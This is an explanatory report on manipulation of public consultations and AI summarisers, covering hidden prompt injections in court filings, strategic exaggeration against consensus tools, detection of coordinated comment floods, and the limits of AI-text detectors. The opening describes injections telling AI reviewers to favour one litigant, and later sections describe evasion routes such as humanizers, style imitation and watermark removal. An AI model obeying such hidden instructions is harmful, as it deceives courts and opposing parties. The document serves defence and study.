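In July 2026, Matthew Elliott, representing himself in a lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group, used white three-point type to hide instructions in filings to a Connecticut court (Koebler, 2026, *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing Telling AI to Side With Them*). The court found that the text directed any AI system reviewing the filing to produce only output that favoured Elliott (Berman, 2026, *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*).

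The attack could not have worked, because the court does not use AI to process documents. The court discovered it when someone noticed odd white space on the page. On 6 August, Judge Walter Spader Jr. took away Elliott's right to file electronically, so Elliott must now bring his filings to the court on paper. Bush and Gray believe this is the first US decision to punish a prompt injection aimed at a court.

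Elliott told Koebler that he had been auditing the court's systems. He argued that the instruction would have revealed any use of AI by the court, and that nobody would have discovered it if the court used none. The judge objected to the secrecy, writing that parties who try to influence a decision must do so openly, so that the other side can hear the argument and respond. The same objection applies to a hidden instruction in a public comment, which other commenters can't see or answer.

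In a Brazilian case from May 2026, two lawyers hid instructions aimed at the court's AI system. The court fined them 10% of the value of the claim and referred them for discipline, according to Bush and Gray.

None of these incidents involved a public consultation. The British vaping bots could not have used the method, because they left every text box empty. The fake comments on net neutrality date from before agencies used language models to summarise comments. Such an attack might already have happened without the agency noticing, because a manipulated summary can read as well as any other.

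### Exaggeration

A participant can also pull a consensus statement towards an extreme without any hidden instruction, by overstating their view. The simplest case is an average. Suppose five people name the fee they would put on a gas furnace, and their honest answers are $20, $40, $50, $60 and $80. The average is $50. If the person who wants $80 says $230 instead, the average rises to $80.

Theorists call a method strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. *The Limits of Tolerance* (2025) concludes that a strategyproof method cannot use averaging where people have a stake in the result and can misstate their views. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) notes that the usual methods for training AI on people's preferences are not strictly strategyproof either, and offers a method that limits the gain from lying but does not eliminate it.

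The Habermas Machine combines people's rankings, which gives it some protection against a single submission taking over. Someone can rank a favourite no higher than first, however passionately they write about it. Tessler and colleagues explain that an earlier version compared the strength of people's preferences, which may have made it easier to gain influence by exaggerating a like or dislike.

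People can still misstate the order. Imagine nine neighbours discussing garden bonfires, with three possible statements:

- Four want a ban, would settle for bonfires at weekends only, and like the current rules least.
- Three want to keep the current rules, would settle for weekends only, and like a ban least.
- Two want weekends only, and prefer a ban to the current rules.

If everyone is honest, the weekend compromise beats a ban by 5 to 4 and the current rules by 6 to 3. But if the four who want a ban write that the compromise would be worse than doing nothing, the current rules beat the compromise by 7 to 2. A ban beats the current rules by 6 to 3, and the compromise still beats a ban by 5 to 4, so every option loses to another. The Schulze method, a voting rule that the Habermas Machine can use, in effect sets aside the narrowest of these three results, so the ban wins.

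The tactic is risky for people who don't know what the others think. If the two moderates had preferred the current rules to a ban, the same exaggeration would have made the current rules win. In the Habermas Machine, the four would also have to write opinions that led the software to predict the false ranking. Tessler and colleagues expect that some people could learn to manipulate the results through repeated use, even without understanding the system in theory.

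Researchers have not fully tested how well the Habermas Machine withstands such behaviour. An assessment of the system in *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) warns that a very extreme opinion might have more influence than others. It suggests that the round of criticism may help, since other members can object to a skewed statement. It also finds the system susceptible to coordinated, biased input and describes its safeguards against attacks as limited.

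Counting stances reduces the reward for exaggeration, because a furious opponent and a mild one each count once. But it does not affect the written part of a summary, where a vivid overstatement may still get more space. An injection detector would not catch the overstatement, since the comment contains no instructions. Officials who read the comment would do little better, because a tactical exaggeration can look exactly like a sincere extreme view.

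## Which traces give a coordinated campaign away?

Investigators can rarely tell from a single comment whether its sender means it. They learn more from how comments arrive, how closely they resemble one another, and whether the people named on them remember sending them. They can study these traces without deciding whether a person or a language model wrote the text. Most of the traces are better evidence of coordination than of fraud, because lawful campaigns leave them too.

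### Technical records

The UK health department identified the vaping bots partly because their data was, in the UK government's words, "incompatible with the survey flow" that people follow when they fill in the form by hand. In an online questionnaire, the next question often depends on the last answer. Suppose that a form asks for an organisation's name only if the respondent claims to represent one. A response that gives an organisation's name but is marked as coming from a private individual could not have come through the form as displayed. A script that sends answers straight to the server, without loading the pages, can easily produce one.

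The department has not said which impossible combinations it found. Such combinations are still strong evidence, because real people can't produce them merely by being numerous or well organised. They do have a few innocent causes, such as when a respondent goes back and changes an answer but the software keeps the answers to later questions. An attacker can avoid producing them by having the script operate the real web page, as Max Weiss did in his Medicaid experiment.

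Bursts of responses are easier to see, but a campaign can also avoid them more easily. Valid responses to the vaping consultation arrived at an average of about 21 an hour, so thousands in an hour would stand out. But a sender could have erased the majority for restricting disposable vapes with 16,530 fake responses, or only about 12 an hour over the full eight weeks. Honest responses also come in bursts, for example after a television report or an email to a charity's members.

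Counting internet addresses has similar limits. Everyone in a university or hospital may appear to share one address, and an attacker can rent thousands. Weiss used only 21 addresses for his 1,001 comments.

US agencies have had less evidence to work with than the British department. SmallGovCon's *GAO Recommends Improvements For Comments on Proposed Federal Agency Rules* summarises a 2019 audit of ten agencies by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The auditors found that nobody could link the internet address and time of an online submission to a specific comment. An agency might therefore notice a burst of comments but be unable to tell which ones belonged to it.

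### Copies and near-copies

The simplest way to find copies is to compute a hash, a short code that is the same for identical texts but changes if even one character is different. *When Models Disagree* (2026), a study of how language models analyse public comments, used this method on 1,260 comments from one docket. The researchers removed differences in capitals, punctuation and spacing, then hashed the first 500 characters of each comment. They found that 475 were near-duplicates of one of nine campaign letters.

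This method works well when supporters add a paragraph to the end of a form letter. It misses supporters who add a sentence at the beginning, and it wrongly groups people who share an opening but then make different points. The researchers treated comments shorter than 350 characters as unique, so the method would also miss a flood of one-line messages.

A more flexible method compares overlapping sequences of words. Take this comment:

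"The fee on gas heaters will raise costs for families like mine."

It has twelve words and therefore ten three-word sequences, starting with "the fee on" and "fee on gas". The usual measure of overlap, called Jaccard similarity, is:

overlap = sequences in both texts / different sequences in either text

| Second comment | Shared sequences | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The fee on gas heaters will raise bills for families like mine. | 7 of 13 | 0.54 |
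| The fee on gas heaters will cut costs for families like mine. | 7 of 13 | 0.54 |
| Households like ours would pay more if you tax gas heating. | 0 of 19 | 0 |

The second comment in the table takes the opposite side but gets the same score as the first. The third scores zero, although it makes the same argument as the original.

Some researchers compare characters instead. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) removed mass campaigns from 40 federal dockets on AI by looking for comments with a character similarity above 0.90. Measured by single-letter changes, the first two comments in the table are 94% and 92% similar to the original, so such a rule would treat both as copies. An agency that counts stances should therefore label each comment's stance before merging similar comments.

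Small edits lower the overlap less in longer texts. In a 200-word letter, changing one word leaves an overlap of about 0.97. Changing every fifth word reduces it to about 0.25, and changing every third word reduces it to zero, although two-thirds of the words are unchanged.

Comparing every pair is impractical in a large collection, since ten million comments make about 50 trillion pairs. MinHash is a shortcut:

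1. The software gives every word sequence a number that looks random but is always the same for the same sequence.
2. For each comment, it keeps only the smallest number.
3. It repeats this with, say, 100 different numbering schemes, so that each comment has a signature of 100 numbers.
4. The share of positions where two signatures agree is an estimate of the overlap between the two comments.

This works because, under each scheme, every sequence found in either comment is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two minimums match only if the sequence with the smallest number is in both comments, so the chance of a match equals the overlap. With 100 schemes, the estimate for a pair with an overlap of 0.54 has a standard error of about 0.05. The software can limit its comparisons to comments whose signatures partly match.

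In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) used MinHash to find near-duplicates among 10.79 million comments from Regulations.gov. About 73% of the comments had no near-duplicate. Another 20% fell into 424 groups of more than 1,000 comments each. The largest group contained about 98,000 comments on a 2017 review of national monuments.

The 73% is better understood as an upper limit on the share of comments that people wrote independently. Spangher and colleagues explain that campaigns increasingly use software that reorders sentences or swaps synonyms, and that MinHash counts each version as a separate text. They did not try to find these paraphrases, and they call detecting them an open research problem.

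Embeddings can catch some coordinated campaigns. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The data scientist Jeff Kao used a related method, semantic clustering, on the FCC's net neutrality comments. He wrote on HackerNoon that it was very good at finding comments made by swapping synonyms, while typical string matching was not. Fortune (2017) reported that he found more than 17 million of the 22 million comments were duplicates or close parallels, but he attributed many of them to "legitimate public mailing campaigns".

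Even without coordination, people who agree write texts with similar meanings, so no similarity threshold can show whether a thousand versions of a complaint came from one author or a thousand people.

Jensen's *Public Engagement on Rule Making in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a duplicate detector developed by University of Oklahoma researchers studying "opinion spam", their term for mass, computer-generated and fake comments in rulemaking. The detector used the structure of the language and machine learning that did not need labelled examples. It was more than 90% accurate, compared with 85% to 87% for existing methods. Then, Jensen writes, generative AI "changed everything". He reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can now produce 10,000 unique comments in a couple of minutes, of any length and for any position, and that detection lags behind.

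The accuracy figure applies to duplicates like those in the FCC docket, so it does not show how well the detector would handle paraphrases by a current model. Finding plain duplicates is still worthwhile. In one of Jensen's experiments, people read about an invented gun regulation on a copy of Regulations.gov, and some saw opinion spam among the comments. Duplicates discouraged the great majority of participants, but the most engaged commented anyway and became more confrontational.

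Outsiders often can't run these checks. Agencies may post duplicates individually, attach them to a single comment, or publish only a count, according to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2019). If an agency posts one copy and a total, outsiders can't see the names on the other copies or when they arrived.

### Timing, argument order and names

A set of comments can be suspicious even if no two share a sentence. Social media researchers look for accounts that behave alike more often than chance would explain, and connect them in a network. Most such methods depend on identical links, repeated hashtags, copied text or close timing, according to *TeleTwin*'s (2026) review of earlier work. Language models remove the need to copy text, and a sender can easily vary the timing.

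The net neutrality docket had almost every pattern of this kind. Pew Research Center's *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality* (2017) found that only 6% of the comments were unique and that seven texts made up 38% of the total. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments arrived in the same second, with surges on both sides of the dispute. An organisation could have caused such a surge by gathering signatures for weeks and then uploading them in one file, but 75,000 people could not have submitted comments in the same second by coincidence. If an organisation did upload them together, the timestamp records the upload, and the organisation's own files would show when people signed.

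Names and email addresses also provide evidence. Radio World reported that thousands of submissions had repeated names or entries such as "The Internet" and "17-108", the docket number. Pew Research Center found that 57% of comments used temporary or duplicate email addresses, but these were not necessarily all fake, since some people give a throwaway address to avoid spam. The Technology Policy Institute's *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2020) describes a search of all 22 million comments by email domain for likely made-up names or misused identities.

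These searches find carelessly invented identities. They would have missed most of the comments from LCX, an advertising firm that copied names and contact details from real people's leaked records. Odd names like "The Internet" will probably become rarer too, because a language model can make up any number of plausible ones.

Comments reworded from the same letter may keep its arguments in the same order. Five points can be arranged in 120 ways, so two people who chose an order at random would match less than 1% of the time. Hundreds of differently worded comments that follow the same order therefore probably have a common source. That source may not be a campaign, because people who respond to a consultation paper tend to follow its order, and people who watched the same video may repeat its points in sequence. An attacker can also tell the model to shuffle the arguments. The signal is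 most useful when the shared order is unusual and doesn't match the agency's own document.

### Too little variety, or too much

A crowd that one person invents with a language model may have fewer ideas than a real crowd. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) measured how much variety different prompting methods can produce. Yao asked seven models 100 open-ended questions from real users' chats, on subjects such as religion, gender politics and economic systems.

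The experiment varied how much the prompt revealed about the person the model should imitate, from nothing, through a one-sentence occupation, to a life story of about 150 words. It also varied the format, using a single reply, a three-round interview, or a discussion among five imagined people. A language model then extracted each opinion as a separate sentence, and Yao used embeddings to measure how far apart the opinions were on average.

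Giving the model only an occupation, such as "You are an elementary school teacher", produced most of the gain in variety. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location did not consistently help, and it reduced variety on three models. Telling the model to consider diverse perspectives had almost no effect, nor did raising its temperature, the setting that makes its word choices more random. The occupation increased variety about 2.5 times as much as the best of the four simple techniques that Yao tried.

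Finding a wider range of opinions required different people and different formats. When Yao divided 20 imagined people into four groups, between 59% and 82% of the kinds of opinion found in one group did not appear in another. When interviews were compared with group discussions, about half of the kinds found in one format were missing from the other, after allowing for differences due to chance.

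An agency could compare the number of distinct arguments with the number of comments. If 5,000 differently worded comments contain only a dozen arguments, while 5,000 comments from an earlier consultation contained a hundred, the newer comments are probably coordinated. An attacker who simply asks one model for 5,000 "diverse" comments could well be caught this way.

For an attacker, the same results suggest using a long list of occupations, mixing the formats and skipping detailed biographies. This is easy to do. An attacker who wants to push one theme up the ranking can vary the flood only so far, because it has to keep repeating that theme. But an attacker who cares only about the percentage opposed can give as many different reasons as the model can supply.

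Yao compared the models' outputs with one another and did not measure a human crowd on the same scale, so an agency can't use the study to decide how little variety is suspicious. The study's questions were also broader than those in a typical consultation, where people may have only a few things to say about, for example, a parking charge.

Spangher and colleagues compared five models with real commenters on 558 federal dockets, asking the models how each proposed rule should change. The models addressed 78% to 99% of a proposal's provisions, while the human commenters addressed 46%. About 60% of GPT-5-mini's points were procedural, compared with 16% of the human points. Fewer than 1% of its points drew on experience, compared with 6% of the human points. Asking a model to write as a particular kind of commenter, such as a labour union, changed its stance and style more than the substance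 of its arguments.

A batch of comments that covers every clause evenly and never mentions anyone's life would therefore be worth checking. But models write this way when nobody tries to disguise their output. An attacker could supply the missing material by giving the model real testimony or a list of local grievances, and Weiss's much weaker model had already invented a social worker's career.

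Too much variety can be suspicious as well. Benton Institute's *How a bot made 1 million comments against net neutrality look genuine*, a summary of a Quartz article, points out that real people would be extremely unlikely to submit over a million variations on one narrow theme without any two being identical. If 1,000 supporters used a form that could produce 6,561 different letters and chose their phrases at random, they would submit about 76 identical pairs. Real supporters would produce more, because many would accept whatever phrases the form showed first. If no letters repeat, software probably chose the combinations.

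Even that would not settle whether the senders consented. The Technology Policy Institute notes that a comment assembled from ready-made phrases is not necessarily fraudulent if a real person chose the phrases and signed it.

### Why lawful campaigns look the same

A mass comment campaign aims to get many people to act together. Its organisers write the arguments, choose the day and often send the messages through their own software, so they create most of the traces that investigators look for.

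| Trace | Possible fraud | Possible lawful cause |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of comments in one second | A script sends invented comments | A charity uploads signatures it collected over weeks |
| One internet or email address | One person poses as many | A platform sends messages for its users |
| Nearly identical texts | Someone files one letter under stolen names | Supporters sign a form letter |
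| Same arguments, different words | A model paraphrases one brief | Members put a newsletter's points in their own words |
| Temporary email addresses | The sender invents contact details | People want to avoid spam |
| Impossible path through a form | A script bypasses the web page | The software keeps answers that a respondent went back and changed |

The emails against Southern California's gas heater rules are consistent with either astroturfing or a genuine campaign, since real outreach by CiviClick could also have produced the surge and the shared address.

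*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) makes the general point that not all coordinated patterns come from manipulation. A rule that discards whatever looks coordinated is likely to catch many honest campaigns but only the clumsier frauds, because an honest union or church group has no reason to hide its coordination and a competent fraudster does.

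Combining traces helps only if they are independent. One platform can produce a burst, a shared address and similar wording, so these three signs together may be no stronger than one. An impossible path through the survey adds more, because real people filling in the form for a campaign would hardly ever produce one. The most direct evidence is the organiser's record of what each person agreed to, if the record is genuine. Without such a record, the agency has to ask the people themselves.

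### Asking the people named

The South Coast air district's cybersecurity team checked the CiviClick emails by asking 172 people whether they had submitted a comment or authorised somebody else to send one. Government Technology reported that five people replied, and three of them said they had done neither.

Treat the five as a random sample for the moment, and let p be the share of all the named people who would deny involvement. The exact 95% interval, known as the Clopper-Pearson interval, leaves out any value of p that would make the result too surprising in either direction:

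- If p were 14.7%, three or more denials in five replies would happen only 2.5% of the time.
- If p were 94.7%, three or fewer denials would happen only 2.5% of the time.

The interval between those two values is so wide that it fits both a campaign in which most people consented and one in which almost nobody did.

For larger samples, a simpler formula gives the number of replies needed for a margin of error m:

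replies = p(1 − p) × (1.96 / m)²

The number is largest when p is one half, so an agency that doesn't know p can safely assume that value. The last column below shows how many people the agency would have to contact if people replied at the district's rate of 5 in 172.

| Margin of error | Replies needed | People to contact |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 percentage points | 97 | about 3,300 |
| ±7 points | 196 | about 6,700 |
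| ±5 points | 385 | about 13,200 |
| ±3 points | 1,068 | about 36,700 |

An agency could learn from about 100 replies whether the problem was small or large, and could make a fairly precise estimate from about 400. The number of replies needed barely depends on the size of the campaign, so 400 would be about as informative for two million comments as for 20,000.

An agency may need fewer replies if it only wants to check that denials are rare. If it reaches 59 randomly chosen people named on comments and all of them confirm their comments, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the named people would deny theirs.

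The formula assumes that whether people reply is unrelated to their answer, which is doubtful. Someone angry about a stolen name may be more likely to write back, while someone who clicked a button months ago may have forgotten it. Suppose an agency picks 400 people at random, 240 reply and 72 of those deny sending anything. The denial rate is 30% among those who replied, but among all 400 it could be anywhere from 18%, if everyone else consented, to 58%, if nobody else did. An agency would do better to telephone 400 people repeatedly than to email 13,000 once, because the range narrows only when a larger share of the people chosen reply.

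GAO sent a two-question survey to more than 10,000 randomly chosen commenters, asking whether they had submitted the comments linked to their email addresses. The comments came from rulemakings at ten agencies that were open for comment between 2013 and 2017. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2021) estimates that, depending on the agency, 48% to 87% of these people had submitted the comments and 5% to 30% had not. The margins of error were nine percentage points or less.

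Later investigators can compare a suspect campaign with those results. If 20% of the people in it deny submitting their comments, the campaign is within the range that GAO found across whole agencies, whereas 60% would be far above that range. The comparison is rough because some of GAO's respondents were asked about comments from years earlier and probably denied some they had forgotten. An agency that asks within days and shows people the text should get fewer mistaken denials.

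The method also requires a way to reach people, and at eight of GAO's ten agencies, most comments had no email address. Invented people can't deny sending a comment, so if the FCC had written to a random sample of the names on the Californian student's 7.7 million comments, most emails would probably have bounced or received no reply, with hardly any denials. An agency should therefore report how many messages failed to arrive, how many people did not answer, and how many denied sending a comment.

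## Can software tell whether a comment was written by AI?

Online workers did no better than guessing when they tried to identify Max Weiss's AI-generated Medicaid comments, so officials have reason to hope that software will do better. In June 2026 some US agencies were considering systems to screen out comments that AI might have generated, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). The best detectors now recognise undisguised AI text of a few hundred words almost every time, and they rarely mistake human writing for AI. They are much less reliable on very short comments and on text reworked to avoid detection. Even a correct detection doesn't show that a comment is fake, because honest people use AI too.

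### How detectors work

Some detectors are statistical tests of how predictable a text is. A language model gives a probability to every word that might come next. The test looks up the probability of each word the writer actually used and averages the results:

surprise = −(1/N) × Σ log P(word | the words before it)

Here N is the number of words. AI text tends to have low surprise, because a model mostly picks words that models assign a high probability. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) reports an average of 3.30 for Czech texts from newspapers, magazines and books, and 2.14 for GPT-4o's versions of them. But thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT averaged 2.34, so a cut-off chosen for newspapers would wrongly flag many abstracts that students wrote themselves. Newer tests try to correct for this. One, called Binoculars, divides the text's surprise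 by the surprise of one model's predictions for the same passage, as measured by another model. Tests of this kind need no labelled examples, but they need enough words for a stable average and a scoring model that works well in the language.

Some detectors, including the commercial products Pangram and Originality.ai, are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI text. A classifier needs examples from current models and from the kind of writing it will judge, and it goes out of date without them.

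A watermark is a hidden pattern that the model's maker adds as the model writes. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at every step, and the model slightly favours one half. Anyone with the key can count the favoured words. In a 200-word comment, an ordinary writer would use about 100 of them, and the chance of using 130 or more is about 1 in 75,000. In a 40-word comment, the same proportion or higher (at least 26 favoured words) would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

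Watermarks depend on the cooperation of the AI model's maker. The EU's AI Act requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI output, and California has a similar law, according to *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025). Google's SynthID was the first text watermark in a commercial product. There is still no common standard, as *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out. An agency would therefore need a separate check for each maker's watermark, and an attacker could avoid all of these checks by using a model that doesn't add one.

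Rewriting can also remove a watermark, though how easily depends on the watermark's design. The best paraphrasing tool in *Vaporizer* (2026) removed SynthID's mark from only 14% of samples. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a different watermark, and paraphrasing left 35% of one model's texts detectable and 57% of another's. Watermarks can also be forged, which could make a real person's letter look AI-generated.

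### Accuracy on ordinary text

In the first years after ChatGPT's release, some researchers argued that detection was bound to weaken as models came closer to human writing. The mathematics is simple. Any detector flags some set of possible texts. Its catch rate is the chance that a model's text falls in that set, and its false-alarm rate is the chance that a person's text does. Therefore:

catch rate − false-alarm rate ≤ D

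where D is the largest gap between those two chances for any set of texts. If D fell to 0.3, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate could catch at most 31% of AI text. If models wrote exactly as people do, D would be zero and no detector could beat guessing.

The argument is valid, but it doesn't establish when models will get that close, and in their normal style they haven't yet. For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews and novels, and had four language models write matching ones. With every detector set to the same cut-off, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on which model wrote them. GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged 0.7% of the human passages and missed at most 2.9% of the AI ones. An old open classifier,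 trained on the output of GPT-2, flagged 95% of the human passages.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on 500-word passages. The human passages came from 99 established bloggers, short-story writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the AI passages, some from a simple prompt and some by imitating an author's style from five samples of their work.

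| Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | Plain AI text missed | Style-imitating AI text missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | under 1% | 18% |

All three detectors missed at least 24% of the imitations of scientific writing. Anyone flooding a consultation could easily imitate the style of real comments, because the public files of earlier consultations contain many examples.

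A detector that raises no false alarms on 495 human passages could still wrongly flag about 0.6% of human writing, or 600 people in a consultation with 100,000 honest responses. The public may also write differently from professional writers. When Pew Research Center ran a free version of Pangram on web pages from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, the tool flagged about 1% of pages on .com sites and 0.2% to 0.4% of those on .gov sites.

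### Short and rewritten comments

Many public comments are only a sentence or two long. Jabarian and Imas found that on passages under 50 words, Pangram's false alarm rate rose to as much as 2.5% for one genre, restaurant reviews. GPTZero missed a fifth of the short restaurant reviews that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote, and Originality.ai returned no score for some passages. Most detectors have a recommended minimum length, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), and the minimum was 300 words for Turnitin, a company that sells detection to schools.

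Simple paraphrasing once reliably fooled detectors, but it can now backfire. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a small model lightly reworded ChatGPT's answers, and every detector then distinguished them from human text at least as well as before, apparently because the small model left its own traces.

"Humanizers", tools made to evade detection, have had very different results across tests. When Jabarian and Imas put their AI passages through one called StealthGPT, Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones, while GPTZero missed around half or more in most genres. A year later, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used Undetectable AI on AI-written abstracts of academic papers, and both detectors missed more than 96% of them. A newer version of Pangram did better against another humanizer in *IdeaLens* (2026), where its catch rate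 fell from 98.1% to 78.5%. Detectors and humanizers keep changing in response to each other, so a published catch rate is a poor guide to how well a detector will do against an attacker who picks this month's best tool. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the humanized abstracts kept their meaning, but someone who only wants to add 5,000 objections may not care about a few garbled sentences.

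People who write their own comment and then ask a chatbot to improve it risk having it flagged as AI-written. Karr and colleagues took abstracts from 2013 to 2015, none of which Pangram or GPTZero flagged, and had Gemini 3 Flash polish them. Pangram then flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For recent abstracts, the figures were 80% and 49%. The prompt asked for better and more human-sounding prose, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. Lighter help seems safer. NeurIPS (2026), a machine learning conference, tested Pangram on ten passages that GPT-5.5 had only proofread or lightly copy-edited, and Pangram flagged none of them.

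These results are a problem for any agency that wants to screen comments, because a detector is quite likely to flag a resident who openly has a chatbot tidy her letter and may well miss a fraudster who uses a good humanizer.

### Second-language writers

The best-known criticism of detectors dates from 2023, when Liang and colleagues ran seven of them on 91 English essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL language exam. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of these essays as AI-written, compared with 5.1% of essays by American eighth-graders. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their text more predictable. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that having ChatGPT improve the word choices made the essays less likely to be flagged, whereas polishing made the abstracts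 three years later more likely to be flagged.

Al Ali and colleagues ran a later commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same two sets of essays. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones, which is a big improvement but still a serious bias. In Czech, they found no consistent bias against second-language writers. Czech has complicated word endings, and learners' mistakes made their writing less predictable to the model.

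Free detectors are unreliable. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 of them on academic manuscripts that second-language writers had sent to an editing company between 2018 and 2022. False-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Corrections by a human editor raised one detector's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. (The company, Wordvice, employs one of the researchers.) Binoculars raised no false alarms, but the study did not test whether it could detect AI text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated that, on ordinary web pages, Binoculars flagged AI text hardly more often than human text. Detectors do even worse in smaller languages. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), one public detector flagged 81.4% of human passages in Kazakh.

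### How many of the flagged comments are innocent?

The chance that a flagged comment is genuine depends on the share of comments that are fake as well as on the detector's error rates. Suppose that a consultation receives 10,000 comments, of which 5% are fakes written by AI and the rest are genuine comments written without it. The detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine comments.

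| | 5% synthetic | 0.5% synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic comments | 500 | 50 |
| Synthetic comments flagged | 475 | about 47 |
| Honest comments | 9,500 | 9,950 |
| Honest comments flagged | 95 | about 100 |
| All flagged comments | 570 | about 147 |
| Share of flagged comments that are honest | 17% | about 68% |

When 5% of comments are synthetic, one in six flagged comments comes from an honest person. That share rises to two in three when only 0.5% are synthetic, even though the detector's error rates are the same. An agency that deleted every flagged comment would therefore do the most harm, relative to the benefit, in consultations with few synthetic comments.

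The example favours the detector by assuming that honest people never use AI. Suppose a fifth of the 9,500 honest commenters in the first case let a chatbot write their text, and the detector catches 95% of those texts too. It now flags 2,356 comments, of which 1,881, or 80%, are honest. Even a perfect detector would do little better, because 1,900 of the 2,400 comments it flagged, or 79%, would be honest.

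### AI use and sincerity

The remaining errors come from asking the wrong question. Whether AI wrote a comment and whether its sender means it are separate matters, and all four combinations occur:

| | The named sender holds the view and approved the text | The named sender does not hold the view or never approved the text |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote it | A tenant has a chatbot turn her notes about damp into a letter | A program sends letters from 5,000 invented tenants |
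| A person wrote it | A tenant types her own letter | A contractor types letters and signs them with names from a leaked list |

A detector tests whether AI wrote a comment, but an agency that wants to exclude fakes has to know whether the comment is genuine. Someone paid to lie can type by hand and pass every test. Detectors would probably have been useless against the largest known floods, because the 2017 comments on net neutrality came before the models that detectors are built to recognise, and the British vaping bots left the text boxes empty.

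AI makes comments easier to fake, but its use becomes weaker evidence of faking as more ordinary people write their own comments with chatbots. Excluding AI-assisted comments would also most disadvantage people who find official writing difficult. In *Whose voice counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) had people draft public comments with and without a language model. The model made writing significantly easier at every level of education, though it did not help people understand the policy.

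A sender can approve an AI-assisted comment without having thought much about it. *What do we do when ChatGPT writes in?* (2025), by the consultation analysis firm Global Research, describes this problem. Some respondents had pasted in their whole conversation with ChatGPT, so the firm's analysts could see one-line prompts grow into several paragraphs, with details the respondent never mentioned. Such invented details matter a good deal when a consultation asks for personal experience. The analysts believe they can often spot ChatGPT by its formatting and frequent use of words such as "leveraged", but expect this to get harder. The firm doesn't describe rejecting such submissions. It welcomes the help that AI gives to less confident writers and complains mainly about padding that obscures what they wanted to say.

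Ireland's Office of the Commissioner for Environmental Information, which hears appeals over requests for environmental information, received long AI-written submissions, some of them inaccurate or irrelevant. Instead of using a detector, it stopped accepting appeals by email. People must now appeal by post or through a web form with a word limit, according to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026). One official pointed out that people could still paste AI text into the form, and others worried about those who are not "tech savvy". But the office can apply a word limit to everyone equally without accusing anyone of using AI.

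### Scoring a docket and judging a person

Detectors are more useful for estimating how much of a docket is AI-written, because an analyst can correct the total for known errors without knowing which comments the detector got wrong:

AI share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the first example the detector flagged 5.7% of comments, so the estimate is (5.7 − 1) / (95 − 1), or 5%, which is correct. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this calculation on 5.1 million web pages and estimated that 24% contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They treated pages from before 2022 as human-written, which let them measure false alarms on the same kind of text. An agency could do the same with its own old comments. To measure the catch rate, it would have to generate AI comments on the proposal and test the detector on those.

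The correction works badly when AI use is rare. In the second example, the detector flagged about 1.5% of comments. If its true false-alarm rate was 1.5% instead of 1%, there may have been no AI comments. Similarly, the Technology Policy Institute classified two of 144 comments as fully AI-generated, which is about what a 1% false-alarm rate would produce by chance.

Comparing groups of comments within a docket is often more informative than judging comments individually. If the detector flags 2% of comments overall but 240 of the 400 that arrived through one platform, chance can't explain the difference, as long as the 400 are separate texts. If the 240 are copies of one letter, a single false alarm would flag them all. The pattern doesn't prove that anyone cheated, since the platform may offer its users a writing assistant. But the agency can use it to decide which delivery records to check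 and whom to telephone, without excluding any comments in the meantime.

Discarding one person's comment because of its score is much harder to defend. A plagiarism checker can show the copied passage, but a detector gives only a verdict and a number, which neither the accused person nor the agency can check. The number also depends on choices most people would never hear about. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false alarms on essays from before ChatGPT when it counted only Pangram's "AI" verdicts, and far more when it also counted "mixed" ones.

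Using a detector to exclude AI-written text takes judgement even in favourable conditions, as the NeurIPS conference shows. Its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, required people to write the papers themselves and use AI only for copy-editing. The organisers used Pangram, a detector that scores a paper by the share of its passages that look AI-written. With the usual passages of 250 to 350 words, 42.7% of submissions scored 90% or more. When the organisers cut the passages to about 100 words, to avoid blaming authors for a few AI sentences, that figure fell to 12.7%. They rejected 178 papers, partly on other evidence such as authors' own statements about AI use. For another 123, they gave authors a chance to show with earlier drafts that they had followed the rule.

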